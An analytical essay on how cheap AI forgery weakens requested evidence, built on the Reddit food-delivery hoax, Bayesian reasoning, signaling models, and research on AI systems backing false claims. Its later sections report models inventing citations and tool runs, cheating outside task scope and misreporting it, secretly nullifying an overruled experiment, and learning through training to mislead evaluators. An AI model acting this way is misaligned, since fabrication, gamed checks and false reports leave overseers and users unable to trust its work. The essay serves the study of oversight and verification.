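# Evidence that an AI deceiver can produce on request, and evidence that it cannot

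## Asking for evidence, and what an answer is worth

Supporting evidence is anything offered to back a claim, such as a document, a photograph, a log, a citation, a witness or a proof. Asking for it is the usual way to deal with a doubtful claim in newsrooms, courtrooms and the supervision of AI systems. The practice rests on the seldom-stated assumption that those who tell the truth can produce evidence more easily than those who don't. Generative AI, which writes text and makes images on request, has weakened this assumption for many kinds of evidence, but not all. In what follows, the claimant is the person or AI system that makes a claim and has to support it. The verifier asks for the evidence and judges it, and is called the overseer when the claimant is an AI system under supervision.

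On January 2, 2026, a Reddit user with a new account, Trowaway_whistleblow, posted a supposed confession by a software engineer about to quit an unnamed large food delivery company. The poster claimed that the company held back standard orders so that priority orders would look faster, and that it charged customers a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. The company also allegedly gave each driver a "desperation score", and drivers who immediately accepted bad orders would stop seeing good ones. The post drew over 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. Executives of DoorDash and Uber each publicly denied that it described their company.

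Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for proof and describes the exchange in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster replied within nine minutes on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and said that other newsrooms had wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk. Newton promised to do his best to keep him anonymous but said he needed to verify his identity. The poster himself suggested an employee badge with the name blurred. Newton told him to send it, and the poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats badge. Newton then asked for anything else that would support the allegations. The poster said he was afraid of getting caught, but a few minutes later he agreed to see what he could provide. He did not write again until the next morning, when he sent an 18-page document.

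It was titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling" and carried the name of a supposed Uber research group, a date in October 2024 and the word "Confidential" on every page. Most of it used charts and formulas to describe the AI system behind the desperation score. It also confirmed every other allegation in the Reddit post, including some unrelated to the score, which is odd for a technical paper. It fooled Newton at first because, he writes, he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

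The poster asked when the story would run and mentioned that other reporters had the document too. Newton asked for a current or former coworker who could help him understand it. "Not really," the poster answered. Newton, now suspicious, uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can recognise a hidden watermark in images from Google's generators. Gemini's check indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. Newton then asked the poster for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

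The poster met the two requests that a file could satisfy, but neither of the two that required another person or an identity with a past. The refusals do not prove deception, because a real whistleblower with a job to lose might also refuse both, and Newton had offered anonymity from the start. Stronger evidence came from the watermark and from a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who read the document for Newton and pointed out that such companies run experiments and write them up in narrow papers, rather than putting sinister plans in writing.

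Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found a document like this one highly credible, in large part "because it would have taken so long to put together". Few people would have written 18 technical pages just to trick a reporter. By January 2026, an AI generator could produce the report within minutes and the badge within seconds.

### The likelihood ratio

Newton's remark about effort is about probability, since few liars would have had such a document to send. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an essay on research he took part in as a CIA analyst, Jack Zlotnick called evidence diagnostic when its chances of appearing depend on which hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Zlotnick's example is a report that a foreign power has moved troops to a border.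 If an analyst thinks the movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should change nobody's mind, however long or vivid it is. In practice, evidence is diagnostic when its ratio is far enough from 1 to move a reasonable person's belief.

Bayes' rule tells a verifier how far to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives it in a form that suits this purpose:

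posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds on the claim before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In an invented example loosely modelled on the hoax, a reporter thinks an anonymous allegation is 20% likely to be true and asks for an internal document. A truthful source supplies one with a probability of only 0.6, because many honest employees have no access to such papers or are afraid to copy them. A false source, who must forge the document by hand, supplies a convincing one with a probability of 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.02, or 30, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 7.5 and the reporter's belief from 20% to about 88%.

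If the false source has a generator, its chance of producing the document rises from 0.02 to 0.95. The ratio then drops to about 0.63, the odds to about 0.16, and belief to about 14%. The document is now slight evidence against the allegation, because liars can comply with the request more reliably than honest people can.

| Invented example, prior belief 20% | Document if true | Document if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it arrives | Belief if it does not |
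|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False source forges by hand | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 88% | 9% |
| False source has a generator | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 14% | 67% |
| False source imitates the honest rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

If nearly every liar complies, as in the middle row, a source who produces nothing looks honest, and belief rises to 67% (last column). Verifiers could not rely on this for long. Once forgers learn that reporters distrust prompt compliance, some will plead fear and send nothing, as honest sources do, and the figures will move towards those in the bottom row, where the request yields no information either way. The poster in the Reddit case did this to a small extent when he hesitated before agreeing to look for documents.

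One objection is that anyone can explain away any document by supposing a perfect forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same move in criminal trials. A defendant whose DNA matches the crime scene can always propose that an unknown person with the same genetic profile left the trace, and against that hypothesis the match has a likelihood ratio of 1. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how probable the alternative was to begin with. A genetic double is very rare, so the match is still strong evidence. Forgery was always possible, but a document is now weaker evidence because forgers with generators are no longer rare.

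The probabilities are also judgements, and a reader's existing view of the claim can influence them. Zlotnick noticed that analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union would ship missiles to Cuba also doubted the refugees who said they had seen missiles there. In the hoax, belief made the evidence more persuasive. Newton admits to a "state of wishful thinking", and Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, attributed the post's spread partly to a widespread belief, for which she saw good reason, that algorithms cheat consumers. That belief can justify a higher prior, but a reader who also treats it as evidence that the document is real counts it twice.

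### Ten items from one generator

When items of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a few modest items can together make a strong case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a suspect with prior odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000, a hair match with a ratio of 40 and a DNA match with a ratio of 200. Together the matches bring the odds to 8 to 1 in favour of guilt. Multiplying is valid only if seeing one item does not change the chance of seeing the next, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two security cameras pointed at the same spot fail this condition. If one records a passer-by who resembles the defendant, the other will record the same person, so the second recording adds almost no evidence.

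Courts have made this mistake. At the trial of Sally Clark, whose infant sons had died in 1996 and 1998, a paediatrician put the chance of one natural infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure and told the court that the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. His calculation treated the deaths as independent, but genetic or environmental causes can make a second death in the same family much more likely than the first. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

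Documents from a single generator behave like the cameras. Suppose, changing the invented example, that one false claimant in ten has a generator, which produces a convincing document 95% of the time, while the other nine forge by hand and succeed 2% of the time. Suppose too that an honest source who has obtained one document can supply each further one with probability 0.95. The first document has a ratio of about 5.3 and raises belief from 20% to 57%. Ten documents raise it to only 61%. A verifier who treated them as ten independent confirmations would multiply the prior odds by 5.3 ten times and get odds of more than four million to one. This is a mistake because a false claimant who has produced one convincing document very probably has a generator, and can easily produce nine more.

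A long run of agreement can even make a claim less credible. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this for police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a rare hidden fault, a line-up so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has the fault, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Memory is unreliable enough that many witnesses are unlikely to all agree in a fair line-up, so their unanimity points to the fault.

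In that model the fault is equally likely whether the suspect is innocent or guilty, so a very long run of agreement moves belief back towards its starting point of 50%. A liar's generator is worse, because it is used mainly when the claim is false. If the honest source in the invented example had an independent 60% chance of producing each document, ten documents in a row would lower belief from 20% to between 2% and 3%.

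Corroboration can still be valuable. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares one very strong item of evidence with ten weak, independent items that in theory carry the same total weight. A small chance that somebody is lying limits what the strong item can show but barely affects the weak ones. In a toy model from the same work, a witness rolls a die before reporting the colour of a ball and misreports it whenever the die shows six. This cuts the weight of the report by about half on a logarithmic scale. Ten weak items are therefore more reliable than one strong item, provided that no single liar could have produced all ten.

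Reporters can break this condition without noticing. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) reports that the poster also sent a badge to The Verge. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of Hard Reset, who wrote that the poster had circulated the internal document among journalists. The several newsrooms that held the same document were therefore all relying on one source.

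Nor do second opinions from several AI models escape the problem, though these are verdicts and not documents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err on the same questions and converted the overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if the correlation is 1. Ten judges built from five openly available models had an error correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective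 Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with a panel of nine worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

It is less clear that choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much across companies as within one. In their tests, the gain in independence came from mixing strong models with weaker ones. The measure describes how much information agreement adds, and does not predict whether the majority is right. The three leading models, voting together, were correct on 93% of one test set, but one of them alone did almost as well.

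### Three kinds of claimant

"The claim is false" is a single hypothesis in Bayes' rule, but it covers quite different situations. Zlotnick advised splitting such catch-all hypotheses, since the same evidence can be likely under one part and unlikely under another. Here, the split depends on who or what is making the false claim.

The most familiar case is a person using AI, such as the Reddit poster. The person intends to deceive and uses the generator to do some of the work. A verifier can still ask about the person's legal name, acquaintances and perhaps a job, and a prankster will often give up at that point. A better-resourced operation may not. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes seven fictitious authors through whom an Iran-based influence operation placed almost 100 articles in online publications, using ChatGPT to revise the English. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins",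 had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper and a byline in several other outlets. If Newton's last request had gone to people running an operation like this, they might well have replied with a name and a record of published work.

An AI model can also state something false by mistake and then defend it, because when asked for a source, it generates one in the same way it generated the claim. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a court ever decided a certain point may receive the name of a case that does not exist, and on asking for proof may receive a docket number and a quotation from the ruling. The claim and its support are almost completely dependent, since both come from the same model with the same error. The model need not be trying to deceive anyone, so a verifier who looks for signs of bad faith may find none. The error is still fairly easy to expose by searching the court's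 records, because the model did not choose its citation to withstand that check.

An AI system deceives deliberately when it has the correct answer available, as its behaviour in other settings or its internal workings can reveal, and gives a false one because of the effect on its overseer. How likely it is to produce convincing evidence then depends on the check. A system that can predict what the overseer will examine can make that part sound and put the falsehood elsewhere. Human forgers already do this. The emails that Russian military intelligence leaked two days before the final vote of the 2017 French presidential election included authentic ones, which, as Platformer notes, made the phony ones more believable. An overseer can do things that a reporter can't do with a source, such as putting the same question to the same system a thousand times under different conditions. But the overseer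 may also be relying on logs and explanations that the system wrote.

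## How falling forgery costs change what evidence shows

A request for evidence separates honest claimants from dishonest ones if the dishonest find it harder to meet. Economists have modeled when such requests work since the early 1970s, usually for job applicants and salesmen rather than anonymous sources.

### Signals that cost some people more than others

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Applicants can show their level of education, which takes time, money and effort to acquire. In Spence's example, a weak applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a strong one is worth 2, regardless of education. Reaching an education level of y costs the weak applicant y but the strong one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

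A weak applicant then skips the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and a strong one gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, a weak applicant who got the education would keep 0.5 after paying for it, less than the 1 he earns without it, while a strong applicant keeps 1.25. The employer can therefore tell them apart, even though the education teaches nothing useful for the job.

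Education separates the two groups because it costs them different amounts, so it can still do so if it becomes cheaper for both. If it became ten times cheaper for each group, the employer could require ten times as much, with y* between 10 and 20. But if it cost both groups y/10, no required level would separate them, because everyone would meet a requirement below 10 and nobody would meet one above it. Generators push documents towards this second situation. Forging an internal document used to take an outsider far longer than copying one takes an insider. Now both take minutes, and the insider bears the added risk of losing his job.

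Economists have measured a similar change in job applications, where a letter written for a specific job used to show some effort and skill. Much of the data comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so any information beyond the price bid is valuable.

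Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how closely each application on the site was tailored to the job post. Before language models arrived, employers would pay much more for workers with tailored applications, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

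Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of an AI cover-letter tool that the same site gave to some of its workers. They compared the change in those workers' letters with the change in other workers' letters over the same period. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on work histories, which the tool does not improve.

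In an experiment for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) had candidates write job applications and startup pitches with and without generative AI, then compared evaluators' judgements of the candidates' expertise with the facts. AI made the pitches better but more alike, and the lost information was equivalent to a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors. Evaluators' demand for costlier information, such as background investigations, rose by about 6% to 9%. The paper also presents a model in which AI can reduce screening errors, so easier writing does not necessarily increase them.

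*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models helped weaker applicants most, but mainly in standard passages of the cover letter that have little influence on recruiters, so the applicants got no more interviews. Recruiters who learned about the AI use valued good human-written letters more highly.

These applicants may all have been truthful. The studies measure how a sign of effort loses its value, and provide less evidence about forged facts, such as an invented employer.

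### Talk that costs nothing

A message can carry some information even if it takes no effort or money to send, if the sender and receiver want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

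Suppose an engineer knows how many hours a repair will take, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The client wants to budget exactly that many hours. The engineer wants 10 more, and dislikes a budget above his preferred figure as much as one equally far below it. If the client believed exact figures, the engineer would add 10 to each. But he can credibly say whether the job will take more or less than 30 hours. The client then budgets 15 hours for a short job and 65 for a long one, the averages of the two ranges. An engineer with a 30-hour job would like 40, which is halfway between those budgets, so engineers with shorter jobs prefer to say "short" and those with longer jobs prefer to say "long". If the engineer wanted 25 or more extra hours, no dividing line would lead him to report truthfully, and the client would learn nothing from him.

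Someone who wants the verifier to believe him regardless of the truth is in this last position. His word alone gives the verifier no information, and a document he can produce without effort adds none. In this model, an AI system's unsupported statements are informative if its goals are close to its overseer's, but an overseer who knew that the goals were close would have less need to ask for evidence.

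### Evidence that nobody can fake

At the opposite extreme, a claimant can withhold evidence but can't forge it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't look inside before paying, but they know the seller knows how many apples are in each box. He may label a box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but whatever he writes must be true.

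If no seller labelled his box, and every number of apples from 0 to 100 were equally likely, buyers would pay for 50 apples, the average. A seller with 100 can do better by writing "100". Once he does, buyers know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, and they offer slightly less for it. The seller with 99 then gains by labelling his box, then the seller with 98, and so on. In the end only an empty box has no label, so buyers assume that any unlabelled box is empty. Vague labels fail for the same reason. Grossman points out that "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven".

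Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer takes every report seriously and can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

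If sellers can print any number they like, the argument fails at its first step, because a seller with 40 apples can copy any label that a seller with 100 uses. Everyone writes "100", and buyers go back to paying for 50 apples. A blank label also stops being bad news, since the seller of an empty box no longer has any reason to leave the label blank.

The argument can also fail without forgery, when honest people have no evidence to show. Unlike a buyer of apples, who knows that the seller can count them, a reporter does not know whether a frightened employee can access the internal files.

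Grossman's argument relies on warranties rather than on trust in sellers. A diamond seller can state a weight and promise a refund if an objective party finds the stone lighter, and buyers should treat a seller who offers no such warranty as if he had said nothing. A warranty works only if somebody can check the fact later and the seller is still there to pay, so the anonymous poster of the food delivery hoax could not have offered one of any value.

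### Between the two extremes

Most real evidence can be forged, but only with some effort. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies claimants whose true situation limits which messages they can send, so they can tell some lies but not others. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, uses M(t) for the set of messages that a claimant of type t can send. A message m proves only that the claimant has a type whose set contains m. When a new ability to forge adds m to a liar's set, m proves less.

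*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may or may not have found a rare coin. If he has the coin, he can show it or hide it, but he cannot show a coin he does not have. A photograph used to be nearly as good as the coin, because someone without the coin would have had trouble faking one. With an image generator, he can produce the photograph whether or not he found the coin, but he still cannot produce the coin if he found nothing.

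Bull and Watson also describe a condition they think real evidence commonly meets: each type of claimant has a fullest set of evidence, and anyone who can match that set can match any smaller selection the claimant could have made from it. If this holds and a liar can forge the honest claimant's full set, a verifier gains nothing by asking for a different part of it and has to ask for something outside it.

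The models so far treat each lie as either possible or impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) instead assigns each lie a cost. A claimant of true type t who claims to be type t′ bears a cost of k × C(t′, t), where C rises at an increasing rate as the lie gets bigger, and k scales the cost of all lies. The cost may be a penalty after an occasional audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. When k is zero, the model becomes Crawford and Sobel's costless talk, and as k grows without limit, claims approach the truth.

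In between, almost everyone exaggerates. The verifier expects this and discounts what she hears, so a claimant who told the truth would look worse than he is. She can still work out the true type of claimants in the lower part of the range, but those at the top all make the highest possible claim, so she can't tell them apart. When k is close to zero, this top group includes everyone.

There is an exception when claims have no upper limit. Kartik and colleagues (2007) showed that even a tiny cost of lying can then keep all types distinct, because a higher type can always exaggerate more. This result is little help with a badge, because a badge is either genuine or not.

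### A condition for deterrence

A cruder version of these costs gives a usable rule. Suppose that forging a piece of evidence costs c. With probability p, the verifier detects the forgery and the forger pays a penalty F. Otherwise she believes it, and he gains a benefit B. His expected profit is (1 − p)B − pF − c, so forging does not pay when

c + pF > (1 − p)B

Suppose a successful forgery is worth B = 10,000 to the forger. If a convincing forgery costs 12,000 in skilled labour, he loses money even when nobody checks (p = 0). If the cost falls to 2 and nobody checks, he makes a profit of 9,998. To deter him again, the verifier needs some combination of detection and punishment. With a detection probability of p = 0.5 and a penalty of F = 10,000, the forger's expected cost is 5,002, including 5,000 in expected penalties, and his expected gain is 5,000, so he is just deterred.

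| Chance of detection (p) | Penalty needed when forging costs 2 | Penalty needed when forging costs 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No penalty is enough | None |
| 0.05 | Over 189,960 | None |
| 0.2 | Over 39,990 | None |
| 0.5 | Over 9,996 | None |
| 0.9 | Over about 1,109 | None |
| Above 0.9998 | None | None |

Without any penalty for forgery, the verifier must catch more than 9,998 forgeries in every 10,000. Owners of anonymous accounts usually lose nothing when a reporter detects a forgery, and they can try again. If each reporter independently has a 90% chance of spotting a forgery, a forger who approaches 20 of them has about an 88% chance of fooling at least one, at a total cost of 40.

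A penalty for forgery can replace Spence's difference in cost because it falls mainly on liars, but only if the checker seldom mistakes genuine items for forgeries. If she does so 2% of the time and the penalty F is 40,000, an honest source faces an expected loss of 800 for coming forward, so some honest sources would rather stay quiet. Raising F to make up for poor detection therefore also reduces the amount of true evidence that sources present.

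### Whether an AI system can pay a penalty

A person who forges evidence with a generator can lose money, a job or their freedom. An AI system has no savings for a court to take, and somebody else pays for its computing. The simplest way to keep F above zero is to make the company that built or deployed the system pay. The company can then change the system, but only if somebody traces the false evidence back to the company, and the change may come long after the evidence has done harm.

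Training is another way to penalise fabrication. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a system towards outputs that score well, so F becomes the low score for a detected fabrication and B the high score for an undetected one. With c close to zero, training favours fabrication whenever (1 − p)B is greater than pF. Even if developers set F high enough to reverse this, the system may lower p by learning to make fabrications that the grader misses, instead of learning to stop. After training, a threat of retraining or shutdown can deter the system only if it foresees that outcome and has aims that the outcome would frustrate. No penalty deters a model that invents a citation by mistake, because it has not weighed the penalty against any benefit.

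Kartik's third cost, a dislike of lying, might be more useful here because it can discourage lying even when nobody checks. Developers can try to train a system to dislike lying. But a system that doesn't could still claim to, so the overseer would also need evidence that the dislike is real.

### When checking gets cheaper too

AI may make checking easier as well as forging. If that raises p enough, easy forgery does little damage. A lawyer can check directly whether a cited court case exists by looking it up, like counting the apples in Grossman's example. This argument is weaker for a confidential company document, because an outsider has no register to search and a faster reader still sees only what the claimant supplied.

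The price of a check also matters when forgeries arrive in bulk. If a newsroom receives 100 forged documents for each genuine one and each check costs 50, checking all 101 to find the genuine one costs 5,050. At 0.50 a check, it costs 50.50. The forger, at 2 per document, spends 200 in both cases, so cheap checks can leave him spending more than the newsroom, provided the checks remain accurate when he improves his methods.

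A verifier does not always have to check everything. Carroll and Egorov (2017) modelled a receiver who wants to learn several facts about a sender but can verify only one. She can learn them all by choosing at random which one to verify, provided that looking better on one fact helps the sender less when he already looks good on the others. If it helps him more, this method works only with severe punishments for lying. An exposé that needs both a real employee and a real document is closer to the second case, because a convincing badge helps a hoaxer much more when his document also looks genuine.

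## AI systems that supply support for their own false claims

The best-known early case of an AI model inventing support for its own false claims came from a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, worked in state courts and had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

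Judge Castel wrote in June 2023 that ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz, the plaintiff's lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, supported his argument without citing any cases. When Schwartz typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", Castel wrote, the chatbot "complied by making them up". Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the court ordered copies. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the full text, and it invented that too. The court received excerpts that included judges' names and docket numbers.

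Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two commercial legal databases. Schwartz first suggested to the court that this answer had reassured him, and later that it had confirmed his suspicions. Suspicion was the better response, because a chatbot's assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it confirms invented cases as readily as real ones.

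Details in the excerpts made them look authentic, but the court could check those details. The docket number and citation on Varghese belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that no one of that name had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. Castel also called the legal analysis in Varghese "gibberish", and another invented opinion cited itself as precedent. A better model would have avoided those flaws in the writing, but it could not have added the case to the clerk's records. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague, and their firm, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after clear warnings.

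*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes similar exchanges. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out private working before it answers. The version Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop of its own. In one conversation it gave a large number that it claimed a program had shown to be prime. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake, and when the user asked for the correct number, it said it had closed the program and lost the number. Anyone can test whether a number is prime, but the user could not check the claim about a copying mistake, because o3 had never run a program and there was no output to compare.

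Transluce suggested two causes that might have worked together. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to admit that it can't do something. o3 also lost access to its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it could only produce a plausible account.

### Questions about the model's own conduct

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which tested how well an overseer can find out how a model carried out a long computer task by asking it. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer environment by hacking, but only within a set scope. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.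 Another language model read the record of each run and flagged violations. AISI had checked this monitor against human-identified examples, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

All five models cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

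A model's report that it did nothing wrong is weak evidence that it followed the rules. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, admits it in half of those runs, and never confesses falsely. If it reports no wrongdoing, the chance that it cheated falls only from 10% to about 5%. An admission would be much stronger evidence, since a model that followed the rules would rarely make one.

AISI also could not rely on the models' written reasoning, which often did not mention the cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

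Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether vague rules were the main cause of cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. Because the strictest version both clarified the rules and threatened failure, either might explain the drop.

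Rates may have fallen further since then. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This makes a model's statement that it did not cheat more likely to be true, even if the models are no more likely to admit it when they do cheat.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies from Anthropic, describes a simulation in which direct questions worked better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company and objected to a planned experiment, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly changed the experiment so that it would have no effect, and reported a routine success. The project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files, whether the summary had left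 out any local changes, and whether colleagues should treat it as the run they had reviewed. Gemini then disclosed the change, and later wrote that the questions "left me no room to lie by omission".

AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, which left each model to judge its own conduct. The project lead instead asked about particular facts, so Gemini could not have kept the change secret without stating something false. The difference in questions may explain the better result, but this was only one conversation, and Gemini may have disclosed the change for other reasons.

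Gemini hid a change of this kind in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered and told the team. These counts don't measure how often questioning reveals a hidden change. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so the rates are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

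### Fabrication for someone else

People also ask models to help them support their own false claims. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) describes a test of how readily 13 models would help produce bogus papers for arXiv, the online research repository. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, conceived the test. The requests ranged from naive questions about where to post a pet theory to plans to submit junk under a competitor's name.

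GPT-5 refused or redirected every request that came as a single message. But when the simulated user followed up with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Help included useful information as well as finished papers, so not every model necessarily wrote a fraudulent paper. xAI's Grok-4 at first resisted some of the requests, but then wrote a machine learning paper with invented results. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. In a separate test, Anthropic counted only content that someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30% of the time.

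If one model refuses to forge evidence, a forger can try another, so how hard it is to forge evidence depends on the most compliant model that can do the job.

A user can also hide his purpose from the model. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. An investor asked why the final payout was so low, and the model drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder. When the founder called the spreadsheet entry for this payment outdated and confusing, the model replaced it with a generic one. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite old board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it recognised the problem earlier and refused to send investors the misleading figure.

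### Training that rewards a convincing answer

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions are the scores used to train the first model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators also had the passage, but only three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The other model wrote programs, which students with programming experience had ten minutes to test. After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate than before.

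The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers. The last two columns give the highest likelihood ratio an approval could have, calculated from those rates by assuming that evaluators approve every correct answer.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Highest likelihood ratio before | Highest likelihood ratio after |
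|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical at first, but after training it was more persuasive and included invented statistics that convinced at least one evaluator. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and they were also harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

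Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the problem came from the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

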